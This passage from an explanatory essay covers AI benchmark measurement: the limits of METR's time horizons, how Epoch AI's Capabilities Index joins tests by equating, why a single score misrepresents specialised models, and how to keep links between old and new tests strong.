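Longer tasks solve METR's problem only for a while. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, so adding tasks ten times as long keeps the test useful for about one more year. Measuring a month-long task properly means paying several professionals for a month each, and some of them will fail. Harder exam questions also have to keep pace with models, but an expert can usually answer one in an afternoon.

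### One number for uneven models

Equating school exams works best when both exams test the same subject. Examiners could have pupils take a mathematics exam and a history exam and work out which marks correspond, but a pupil's position on the joint scale would depend on which exam they took.

Scores on different AI benchmarks usually rise together, so a single ability predicts most of them fairly well, but the exceptions have a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

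A single score can badly misrepresent a specialised model. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, scores 95.6 on Epoch AI's index. LLaMA-7B, a general model eight months older and about a fifth of the size, scores 96.0. That comparison would not help anyone choose a model to write code. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 for mathematics and 155 overall.

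The general scale can also change its meaning over time. The tests used to place 2023 models on it cover a lot of knowledge and common sense, while newer tests increasingly involve carrying out work. Equating keeps the numbers continuous through this change, even if they gradually come to measure something else. If a developer now improved only its models' knowledge of virology, the index would hardly move. That is right if the aim is to measure general capability, but it means the index can't replace a knowledge test for someone who wants to know what models know.

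In its update, METR had the same difficulty with tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week on tasks with checkable results is weak evidence that a model can do a week of work that requires judgement.

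*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is a strong reason not to convert an index value into hours and treat the result as a forecast of what an employee could delegate. Some of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work, since METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear goals and has found that agents do worse on messier ones, so the comparison doesn't prove the index wrong about which models are better or how fast they improve on benchmarks.

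Joining tests doesn't undo the effects of preparation either. If developers train their models for many of the benchmarks in an index, all of those scores rise, and so does the ability estimated from them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than other developers. If so, their models are further behind than the index suggests.

### Keeping the links strong

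In the invented example, the distance from X to Z can be estimated only through Y. Suppose luck gives Y one extra percentage point on the old test, raising its score from 95.3% to 96.3%. The estimates of Y's ability, Z's ability and the new test's difficulty then all rise by a quarter of a unit. If Y had scored 50%, an extra point would have raised them by only 0.04 units. Mistakes in an answer key cause similar errors. A model that would get every sound question right but scores 93.5% because of bad ones will seem to have a modest, finite ability.

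Linking two tests well therefore requires models with middling scores on both, and there may be few of them. In the original units of Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain 0.55 a year. If two tests each have a slope of 4 in those units, and the new test's difficulty is more than two years of progress above the old one's, no model can score between 10% and 90% on both. Ofir Press advises launching tests on which models score near zero, but such a test can't be placed reliably on the scale until models improve, unless a third test of intermediate difficulty connects it to the others.

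Overlap between tests also disappears through neglect, because developers stop running new models on old tests and withdraw old models before the next test arrives. The easiest way to protect the scale is to run a few old models on each new test while they are still available, and to keep running new models on the previous test for a short time after interest in it fades.

The scale is always least reliable at the top. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. If a model answered every question on every test correctly, the formula would put no upper limit on its ability. The index therefore has no formal maximum, but it can measure ability only up to the level of the hardest test that some models partly pass.

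New hard tests are therefore still needed, though each needs to do less than MMLU was meant to do. A test that is useful for only eighteen months can still extend the scale if its successor is ready about six months before the first one saturates and enough models take both.
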